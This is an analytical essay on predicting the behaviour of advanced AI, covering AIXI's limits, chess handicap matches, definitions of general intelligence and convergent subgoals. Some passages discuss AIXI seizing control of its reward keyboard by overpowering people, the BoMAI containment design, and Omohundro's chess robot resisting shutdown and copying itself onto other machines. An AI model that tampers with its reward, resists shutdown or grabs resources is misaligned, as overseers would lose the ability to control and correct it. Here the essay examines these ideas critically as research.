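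Hutter reports a proof that, if the environment is computable, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation and reward converge rapidly to the true ones. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that AIXI will get nearly the highest possible reward, however. Suppose an agent's first action is to press one of two buttons, one of which leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. No agent can do well both in this environment and in one where the buttons are swapped. An agent that presses the wrong button will predict its future perfectly but receive no reward.

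*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. Some other agent may do better in a particular environment.

Predicting that an agent will earn near-optimal reward takes stronger assumptions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions one favourable case, in which an agent reasons as AIXI does but considers only environments where what happens next depends on the current state and the action, and where no mistake is permanent. If the agent also looks further and further ahead, its expected future reward approaches the best possible. The prediction therefore requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, that it can recover from its mistakes, and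 that its horizon keeps growing.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that AIXI would probably also interfere with its own reward. Suppose an operator watches AIXI do a task and types each reward on a keyboard. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to outweigh the others. If AIXI then has some way to seize lasting control of the keyboard, even by overpowering everyone who might object, it will find and use it.

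This argument assumes that a program could simulate the world, that AIXI has seen enough to tell "reward follows the key" from "reward follows the task", and that a workable takeover exists. It also assumes that AIXI will keep running for a long time. Suppose the task gives a reward of 0.9 per cycle, and a takeover takes 100 cycles without reward but brings 1 per cycle afterwards. The takeover is then worthwhile only if more than 1,000 cycles remain. If it also has a one in ten chance of failing and leaving AIXI with no reward, it is never worthwhile. Unlimited computing power lets AIXI work out these odds from its beliefs, but doesn't improve them.

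Cohen and colleagues describe a variant for which the prediction fails. Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, works in a sealed room with an operator and maximises only the reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, so nothing BoMAI causes outside can affect that reward. Cohen and colleagues prove, under an assumption they examine empirically, that BoMAI eventually learns this and has no incentive to change the outside world. They also prove that it learns to earn reward at least as well as a human mentor. BoMAI is about as impractical to run as AIXI, so the two predictions differ because of the short horizon and the room, and hardly at all because of computing power.

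AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because all its hypotheses are environments that a program can at least approximate, and AIXI is too hard to compute to appear in any of them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI might predict that dropping an anvil on a certain computer leads to low reward, but it can't consider that the anvil might change how it chooses afterwards, because its plans assume that it will always choose the best action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is also not among the first one's hypotheses, so the proof that it learns to predict correctly doesn't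 apply.

It is less clear how much damage this would do. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", a version that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to explain. They prove that it can fail to learn an environment that repeats its last action. But their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. After a standard correction to its probabilities, it learns any deterministic computable environment. Another version, reflective AIXI, can consider hypotheses as hard to compute as itself, including ones that contain agents like it. The failure is therefore a problem with Hutter's original definition, and other ideal agents may not share it.

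### How the choice of prior changes the behaviour

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which for AIXI means the machine *U*. In the example with two buttons, program B was two bits longer than A. In a language where B is two bits shorter than A, B's probability is 0.8, and AIXI presses the right button even in its last cycle.

Hutter thought that AIXI depended only slightly on the choice of universal Turing machine. There is good reason to think so for pure prediction. When an agent predicts a computable sequence by weighting programs as AIXI does, changing the machine changes the bound on its mistakes only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter prove that no comparable result is possible for AIXI, by constructing machines that make it behave very badly.

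One of these machines makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and AIXI lives for *m* cycles. The machine reads *m* extra bits at the start of every program, and these bits determine which of AIXI's actions it reverses before passing them to the environment. AIXI assigns the same probability to every pattern of reversals, so whichever action it takes, it expects the environment to be equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

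Another universal Turing machine makes AIXI dogmatic. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter show how to give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If AIXI assigns this environment a probability of 10/11, for example, then a deviation can be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Experience can't correct the belief, because while AIXI follows the policy, it observes the same things whether or not deviating would end its rewards.

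Suppose AIXI gets a point for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI follows the policy and averages one third of a point per bit, while an agent that guessed by tossing a coin would average half a point.

Leike and Hutter show that for any policy, there is a prior under which AIXI with a finite lifetime follows that policy exactly. Choosing a suitable goal could make the machine with the button in the previous section look optimal. Here the goal is fixed, and choosing a suitable prior has the same effect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives a prior under which the time-bounded AIXItl never acts.

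These machines are unnatural choices, as Leike and Hutter agree, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This requirement can still admit machines like theirs. If the dogmatic AIXI deviates from its policy only when it expects less than 0.001 from following it, its machine needs 10 extra bits to simulate the standard one. In the other direction, the extra length depends mainly on how hard the policy is to describe, and "always press left" is easy to describe. The proposal also does not specify which machine is the standard. Armstrong and Mindermann had the same trouble defining a reasonable language for explaining human behaviour.

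The bad priors show that unlimited computing power doesn't prevent AIXI from behaving badly, and that a prediction about AIXI has to specify the prior. They don't show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary programming language. Genewein and colleagues note that many people consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but concede that it may matter in practice.

Leike and Hutter also examine an older guarantee, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. They prove that every policy, even one that always presses left, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the policy does at the point where the two first differ, and 0 forever otherwise, so the rival does worse there.

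AIXI's beliefs also depend on how to treat programs that stop producing observations after a while. The usual formula in effect treats this as the agent's death, with a reward of 0 from then on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 1 each time. The dangerous one gives 2 but has a 50 percent chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. If the first reward counts for a half, the next for a quarter and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the signs are reversed, so that the safe action gives −1 and the dangerous one −2, the values become −1 and −2/3. The agent then chooses the dangerous action, despite its lower reward, because death ends the losses. So a prediction that an ideal agent would protect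 itself depends on whether its rewards are above or below zero. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for treating these gaps in prediction as a chance of death, and consider it equally natural to treat them as ignorance.

### Goals that leave an ideal agent without a choice

AIXI's rewards are limited, and most versions also limit its lifetime or discount the distant future. Someone who wants an ideal agent with an open-ended goal might remove these limits. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that removing them can leave the agent with no way to choose between actions.

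Suppose hypothesis *n* has weight 2⁻ⁿ and gives a utility of 4ⁿ. It then adds 2ⁿ to the expected utility, and the sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … has no finite value. An agent like AIXI can't avoid hypotheses of this kind, because short programs can describe enormous numbers. The largest number that a program of a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function, so the penalty for length can't offset this growth. De Blanc constructs such hypotheses so that they fit everything the agent has already seen and give the same huge utility whatever it does next. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use it to compare policies.

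The proof assumes that the agent gives some weight to every computable environment, and that its utility depends on its perceptions and has no computable upper limit. De Blanc finds the assumption about perceptions questionable, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their families instead of their families. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proved in a similar setting that a computable utility function has well-defined averages exactly when it is bounded.

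Whether an ideal version of the pig iron machine can make decisions depends on its utility function. If utility is the number of tonnes it observes, the machine has no basis for any decision. It can compare its options if it uses the bounded function *n*/(*n* + 1) from earlier. De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest solution. He also mentions considering fewer environments, or using a utility function that no program can compute or that concerns something other than perceptions.

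An agent may have no optimal policy even if its utility function is bounded. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/*n* for first pressing a button at step *n*, and 0 if it never presses. It always gets more by waiting one more step, but gets nothing if it waits forever, so there is no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter's proof that an optimal policy exists excludes such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens very late must make very little difference to utility.

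### From ideal agents to limited ones

Some results about ideal agents apply to every real agent. If no agent with unlimited computing power could solve a problem, no limited agent can solve it either, because an unlimited agent could run the same program. For example, if the first press of a button determines the whole outcome and there is no clue which button is better, a program running on a laptop cannot choose more reliably than AIXI.

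But this holds only for what no unlimited agent could do, not for everything AIXI can't do. AIXI can't represent itself because it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, whereas an ordinary chess program could store a complete copy of its own code. De Blanc's infinite averages also need infinitely many hypotheses, so an agent that compares twenty scenarios, each with a finite utility, will always get a finite answer.

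Predictions about what an ideal agent would do are harder to transfer to limited agents. In a chess position that is a draw with best play, exhaustive search gives the same value to every move that preserves the draw. The perfect player therefore has no reason to prefer a move that sets a trap, while a limited player who expects the opponent to make mistakes does. The perfect player will also give up its queen for a forced win forty moves later, while a program with the same goal and the same rules that looks six moves ahead and counts the pieces will keep it.

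A high score doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's average reward over all computable environments, a proposed measure of intelligence. In their proof, the agent follows a table of AIXI's responses to every possible history up to some cycle, then repeats one fixed action forever. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, an agent that copies AIXI for ten cycles comes within 0.001 of its score, even though the two may behave completely differently from then on.

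Predicting a real system's behavior from AIXI requires a separate reason to think that the two are alike in the relevant respect. To interfere with its reward, a system would have to have the reward itself as its goal, model how the reward reaches it, plan far enough ahead, and predict that a takeover would likely succeed. AIXI meets the first condition by definition, and its computing power helps it meet the others. A limited system may fail to meet one or more of them.

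Genewein and colleagues mostly avoid this step by using AIXI as the upper limit on a scale of AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The scale ends at "universal AI", which AIXI defines and which computable systems can only approach. Researchers can then study ASI from below, by extrapolating from current systems, and from above, by asking what limits apply even to AIXI. One such limit is how efficiently any agent can learn from data. This limit applies to average performance across all computable tasks, so a more specialised system, such as a large neural network trained in the usual way, may still beat AIXI on a particular benchmark.

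Genewein and colleagues don't treat this limit as a forecast. They compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, from which an engineer can't immediately learn how to build a modern combustion engine. Simple approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily. Brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain even with more computing power, including chess, where progress came from searching more cleverly. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text resembles a limited version of how AIXI learns to predict, and that current methods might therefore lead a long way towards ASI once developers add planning, though they say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. Finally, they list limits on ASI from physics, logic and the theory of computation, but warn that these don't easily settle whether an ASI could do any particular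 thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

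## Great ability and general ability

A forecaster usually can't work out what a real system will do, any more than she can run AIXI, but she may still be able to predict the outcome. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can be confident that the world champion will beat a beginner, without being able to predict a single move. Many arguments about advanced AI rely on a similar forecast, that a system with much greater ability than ours will achieve its goals, although we can't foresee how.

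### Predicting the result but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, makes the case for such forecasts in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would predict the same move for both, the best one he could find. But he gives Kasparov a higher probability of winning the game, so the belief passes the test for prediction.

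His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived on the other side of the city. To do this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the streets well enough.

A reader's comment in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, objects that coins behave the same way, since nobody can predict a single toss but about half of a long run will be heads. The forecast for the run, however, follows from the probabilities for the single tosses. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a case where the overall forecast doesn't follow from the probabilities for single events.

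Suppose an observer plays against Deep Blue and, at every turn, writes down a probability for each of its possible moves. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. She gives both programs' moves the same probabilities at each turn, but she expects very different results from the games. If she gives sound moves a total probability of 80 percent each turn, RandomBlue has about one chance in 7,500 of playing forty sound moves in a row. When Deep Blue plays a move she thought improbable, she should expect to do worse than before, because its search has probably found something she missed, whereas such a move from RandomBlue should make her expect to win sooner.

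Her forecast for Deep Blue depends on knowing its goal. Suppose Yudkowsky thought it equally likely that his friend was driving him to the airport or to a surprise party. Even if the friend never got lost, the chance of reaching the airport would be only 50 percent.

The forecast also depends on the setting. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and knock the board over.

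### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players have a measure of ability that gives definite probabilities. In the Elo rating system, a player who is *D* points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula doesn't separate wins from draws. A player could average 0.91 by winning 91 games in a hundred and losing nine, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

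The ratings come from earlier games, so the formula predicts new games that resemble them. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who has learned the right replies can always draw. Suppose a child has learned them, and a program is rated 400 points above her because it has a better record against careless opponents. The formula predicts that the program will score 0.91 against her, but the program will score 0.5. Arbital notes that superhuman play is impossible in a simple, closed game once people know the best play.

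Chess is far too complicated for that, but one side can start with fewer pieces. In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, rated 2508, played the chess program Komodo, rated around 3400. In normal games the formula would give Komodo about 99.5 points out of a hundred, according to *Man vs. Machine* (2020), a preview of the match. But Komodo played without one of its knights, and Smerdon won 5–1. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that many experts, including grandmasters, had expected Smerdon to lose heavily.

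A few years later, players who thought an extra knight would be enough were wrong. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a program that chooses its moves with the help of a neural network, trained a network specially for handicap games. Their *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the program gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman an extra knight and still won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost at blitz (a few minutes per player) by 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. With an extra queen and even less time, Nakamura drew the match.

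How well Leela does depends heavily on how long its opponents have to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of games in which Leela started without a rook. In blitz against some of the world's top fifty players, with an average rating of 2714, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. By the Elo formula, that score of 0.754 corresponds to a lead of 195 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2909. In Jerusalem, its opponents had an average rating of 2166 and ninety minutes each, plus thirty seconds a move, while Leela still played at blitz speed. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 0.71 and a performance rating of 2321, almost 600 points lower than in the blitz games.

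In blitz, even a handicap of a queen for a knight is not always enough for a human to beat Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over thirty games at this handicap. Strong players played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman expects each extra minute to make Leela's results noticeably worse.

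More calculation can also make a handicapped program worse. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that a deeper search makes every move look hopeless. Leela then picks the move that would last longest against a near-perfect opponent, even when a riskier move would give a human more chances to go wrong. In tests against programs that imitate human grandmasters, Leela played best without a knight when it searched about 15,000 positions per move. The developers chose 20,000 to be safe, and used only 800 for games without a queen. They later raised the limit for games without a knight to 30,000, and Leela's results against humans improved, for reasons Kaufman couldn't explain. Another player in the discussion objected that a proper search would weigh the opponent's replies by their probability. Kaufman agreed, but nobody had yet found a better method.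 The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in these games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension.

So knowing that a program is far better at chess than any human is not enough to predict who will win. In 2020, experts who knew this expected the wrong winner because they applied a rating from one kind of game to another. Later results do support Yudkowsky's main point, since they show that an ability advantage can outweigh a large material disadvantage. But people learned which disadvantages it could outweigh, and at what speed, by playing the games.

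### Where skill runs out

In some settings, even great skill makes little difference to the result. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculates how a pinball moves between round disks. A small error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, to the size of the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than that, so nobody can predict its path any further. Measuring it 25 times more precisely would add only two bounces. The calculation assumes that the ball's speed and direction are known exactly, and any error in those makes prediction harder.

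The driver on the way to the airport faces uncertainty too, but unlike someone who releases a pinball and can't touch it again, he can correct his mistakes and take another road if one is closed. Skill therefore matters most where an agent can see how things are going and act again before small errors become large ones. A skilled pinball player with flippers is in a much better position than a physicist who has to predict the ball's whole path at the start.

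People who expect a far more capable AI to defeat humanity in a conflict often compare the world to chess. The world is much more complex than tic-tac-toe, and nobody could memorise a safe reply to everything an opponent might do. But a complex setting can still favour one side, as chess does when one player starts without a rook. Forecasters also have no Elo rating for an AI system against humanity, because a rating needs a long record of similar contests. They would need to argue separately for the size of the AI's advantage, the resources each side starts with, and how often the AI can try again.

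### Adding up ability over many environments

A chess rating covers one game, while descriptions of advanced AI usually mention general ability. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to measure it. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give an agent with policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ(*e*) 2^(−*K*(*e*)) · *V*(π, *e*).

The sum covers every computable environment *e* whose total reward can't exceed 1. *V*(π, *e*) is the average total reward the agent gets in that environment, and *K*(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simple environments therefore get more weight, as they do in AIXI's beliefs. The formula counts only reward, so using less computing power doesn't raise an agent's score.

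The single score doesn't show how broad an agent's ability is, and the choice of programming language can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 4 bits, and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A specialist that gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. An all-rounder that gets half the reward in each scores 0.22. If a different language swapped the lengths of the shortest and longest programs, the specialist would score only 0.06 and the all-rounder would still score 0.22.

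The no-free-lunch theorems raise a more basic problem. As Majumdar (2026) summarises them in *The Relativity of AGI*, every learning method has the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible things there are to learn. Suppose a lamp is red or green on each of ten days, and a learner sees the first nine colours and has to guess the tenth. Any nine colours can be followed by either red or green, so across all possible sequences every method of guessing is right exactly half the time, and guessing green after nine green days is no better than guessing red.

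The usual reply is that the real world isn't a uniform mixture of tasks. In a uniform mixture, the past doesn't help predict the future, so neither people nor animals could learn anything. A small departure from uniformity is enough to make learning worthwhile. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the lamp never changes colour, with red and green equally likely, and a 99 percent chance that its colour is random each day. After nine green days, the probability of green on the tenth is about 86 percent.

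This reply succeeds against anyone who uses the theorems to argue that broad ability is impossible. But those who give it concede that "general ability" means ability on some particular mixture of tasks. Legg and Hutter specify the mixture, while people who simply call a system general usually leave it unstated.

### Which tasks, and with what resources

Majumdar concludes that generality is undefined until someone specifies the tasks and the resources. He writes AGI(*A* | 𝒯, μ, Π, *B*) for the claim that an agent *A* is an AGI, where 𝒯 is a set of tasks, μ is a distribution that weights them, Π is a way of scoring performance, and *B* is a budget for computation, memory, practice, time and tool use. The agent has to meet nine conditions. One of them, breadth, requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that the agent scores θ or higher on a task drawn from μ. Others require it to adapt quickly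 to a new task, benefit from earlier ones, and accurately estimate its chance of success.

His most important and simplest result is that the same agent can count as general under one task distribution and fail to under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. This is nearly trivial, but it shows that calling an agent "general" is incomplete without specifying the task distribution. Leela's drop of almost 600 points is a practical example. It also shows why the budget matters, since the main change was how much time the humans had.

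"Undefined" is a little too strong. Majumdar himself proves that for a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions is its score on its worst task. So if an agent does every task in the set well, it does well under every distribution, and nobody needs to choose one. The claim that an agent can do all of these tasks with a given amount of computing power is clear, though demanding, but whoever makes it still has to specify the tasks and the resources.

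Some of the other results are weaker than Majumdar's summary suggests. He claims that arbitrarily small changes to the task distribution can make an agent lose its generality, but this is true only of an agent already at the permitted failure rate. If an assistant is allowed to fail on 5 percent of tasks and fails on 1 percent, it loses its generality only when more than 4 percentage points of the weight move from tasks it can do to tasks it can't. In his proof, the change has to be larger than the permitted failure rate.

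A related theorem about robustness is wrong as stated. Majumdar argues that an agent isn't robust if altering the tasks, such as by rewording them, hurts its performance on any share of them, however small. But his definition of robustness allows a certain share of failures. If it allows 5 percent and rewording hurts the agent on 2 percent of tasks, the agent is still robust. The proof works only when the allowed share is zero.

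His result on transfer, meaning how far practice on some tasks helps with others, is sound but narrower than it first appears. It shows that the expected gap between an agent's average score on *n* practice tasks and its average score on new ones is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much information about the practice tasks ends up in the agent. With *I* = 2 and a hundred tasks, the limit is 0.2. But the new tasks have to come from the same distribution as the practice tasks, so the result doesn't limit how well an agent might do on tasks of another kind.

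Finally, Majumdar argues that no computer program can reliably decide whether an agent is an AGI, and that an AI therefore can't certify its own generality while it improves itself. He relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given non-trivial property. His argument doesn't rule out useful tests, though. The difficulty comes from programs that might run forever, and Majumdar's agents have a limited budget, so a tester can run one on a task until it finishes or uses up its budget. If the set of tasks is finite and there is no element of chance, the tester can try them all. Where that is impractical, a sample may be good enough. If an agent succeeds on 990 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random, its true success rate is probably within one percentage point of 99%.

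### What a general agent has to know

Once someone states the limits, a description of a general agent can support a strong prediction. *General agents contain world models* is the best example. Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

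The paper defines a bounded agent by two numbers, a failure rate δ and a maximum depth *n*. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the bounded agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works internally or whether its preferences are consistent.

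The theorem limits an observer's error when she reconstructs the environment from such an agent's choices. Suppose a robot presses a lift button, and the lift comes 70 percent of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this can give the robot a goal with two alternatives: over a hundred presses, the lift comes at most *k* times, or it comes more than *k* times. The robot must commit to one alternative with its first action. If *k* is 50, a competent robot chooses "more than 50", and if *k* is 90, it chooses "at most 90". The experimenter tries different values of *k* and finds that the robot's choice switches at around 70, so she learns how reliable the lift is without watching it.

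If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. The limit is also about 0.07 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if it can handle goals of depth 1,001. So even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long tasks must have learned a good deal about its environment.

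However, the agent may know little about rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the limit at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than *P*, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues construct one that acts optimally whatever the true probability is, so we can't infer that probability from its choices. Short-sighted agents can therefore pursue their goals optimally without a world-model.

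They also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the formula would suggest. The result may therefore apply to agents that are good at most long tasks but fail completely at a few, although this environment is far simpler than an office or a city.

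The theorem lets us predict something about the inside of a system from its performance, which the phrase "general agent" alone doesn't. Without values for δ and *n*, the formula gives no number. At a depth of 1 it would require dividing by zero, and as the failure rate approaches 1, the permitted error grows without limit. Richens and colleagues point out that in an environment whose workings can't be learned, no agent can be reliably competent at long tasks. Even with all of this specified, the theorem proves only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

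### Whether general skill brings general purposes

The agents in that theorem have no goals of their own and pursue whatever goal someone gives them. With an accurate world-model, an agent could in principle plan for any well-defined goal, including many that nobody trained it on. But a forecaster can't infer from this which goals the agent will pursue when nobody gives it any.

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg argue that skill alone can't give a specialised machine general purposes. They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. When the rabbit sees a salad, that desire gives rise to a new one, to eat the salad. By contrast, they describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human, as desiring to get the pieces on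 a digital board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches and had suitable beliefs about the world, it would also try to persuade people to play against it.

Jebari and Lundborg argue that an agent's new desires have to come from its old ones and can't be more productive than them. Someone can check whether it is raining by looking out of the window, but nothing she sees there can make her want rain unless she already has a desire that rain would serve, such as a wish for her garden to grow. Similarly, AlphaZero's desire to win may lead to a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but it can't lead to a desire to make paper clips, however good AlphaZero gets at chess.

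They direct this argument at a scenario described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which agent-like behaviour emerges spontaneously as a powerful search process looks for solutions. They accept that general agents are possible. A programmer could give a weak machine a very productive desire from the start, as with Iron Ore AI, but they think this is unlikely to happen by mistake.

Critics disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. Jebari and Lundborg define it as the ability to satisfy one's own desires, so AlphaZero can be superintelligent without being general. On that definition, a rock that wanted to stay where it was would also be superintelligent, because no human could match it at staying put. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this because the environments supply the goals, and an agent has to do well in many environments. Critics also object to attributing any desires to a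 thermostat or a robot vacuum cleaner, because the behaviour of these devices can be predicted just as well from Dennett's design stance.

A more serious objection is that systems can acquire desires without deriving them from earlier ones. If every desire came from an earlier one, no machine could ever have its first. Engineers start with a network that has no goals and use a training algorithm to adjust it until it plays a game well. The network gets the goal of winning from these adjustments rather than from an earlier goal. In a varied enough training environment, the same process might produce much broader goals.

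Jebari and Lundborg could answer that training is an outside influence. They already allow for such influences, and discuss natural selection as one that gave animals general agency. This answer preserves their conclusion but makes it much less reassuring, because the conclusion then covers only a machine that keeps reasoning from fixed desires, while developers build advanced AI systems by training them. The answer also makes the dispute with Bostrom depend on whether the training algorithm counts as part of the machine. If it does, general purposes could emerge inside the machine; otherwise they come from outside, though they may surprise the developers just as much.

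The argument does show that a forecaster can't infer general purposes from great skill. To predict a system's purposes, she would have to look at how its developers trained it. For example, AlphaZero's training rewarded only the results of games, which is a better reason to expect it to have no aims outside those games than any general rule about where desires come from.

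## Subgoals that most goals would favour

A forecaster who doesn't know a system's goals may still be able to predict some of its behaviour. If a driver stops at the last petrol station for a hundred miles, a stranger who doesn't know where she is going can still expect her to fill the tank. Some writers argue similarly that a capable AI agent will probably try to stay in operation, keep its goals and gather resources, because doing so would help it achieve almost any final goal. These are the standard examples of convergent subgoals.

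### The argument and its premises

The researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his opening example, a robot built to play chess. Omohundro claims that without special precautions the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program it to do these things. It can't win more games without power, will win fewer if somebody reprograms it to lose, and can find better moves with more computers. Omohundro calls such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

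In 2012 Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis. A subgoal is convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such subgoals. He combines this with the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an intelligent agent need not want what people want.

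The argument requires an agent that has a final goal and chooses effective means to it. The subgoal must help with most of the goals the agent might have, and pursuing it must be worthwhile compared with whatever else the agent could do. Bostrom's definition leaves out this last premise.

A resource can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail. An AI system can face the same kind of choice. Suppose a program has a 0.6 chance of finishing a proof by evening, and a second computer would raise this to 0.8. If it asks for one, it has an even chance of getting it, but if it is refused, the lost time lowers its chance of finishing to 0.3. Asking gives it a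 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 chance of finishing, so it does better to continue with the proof.

Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources so easily that doing so would always be worthwhile. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about its desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because delay and the risk of failure are drawbacks for a great many goals, and greater skill usually reduces both.

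Another philosophical objection concerns what it means for a subgoal to "promote" a final goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of promotion, and that neither of two existing accounts, one based on probability and one on "fit", supports his conclusions about danger.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) make the phrase "a wide range of goals" precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, each with a numerical reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, which collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight later rewards get. They then count how many ways of assigning rewards to states make a particular action optimal.

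They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

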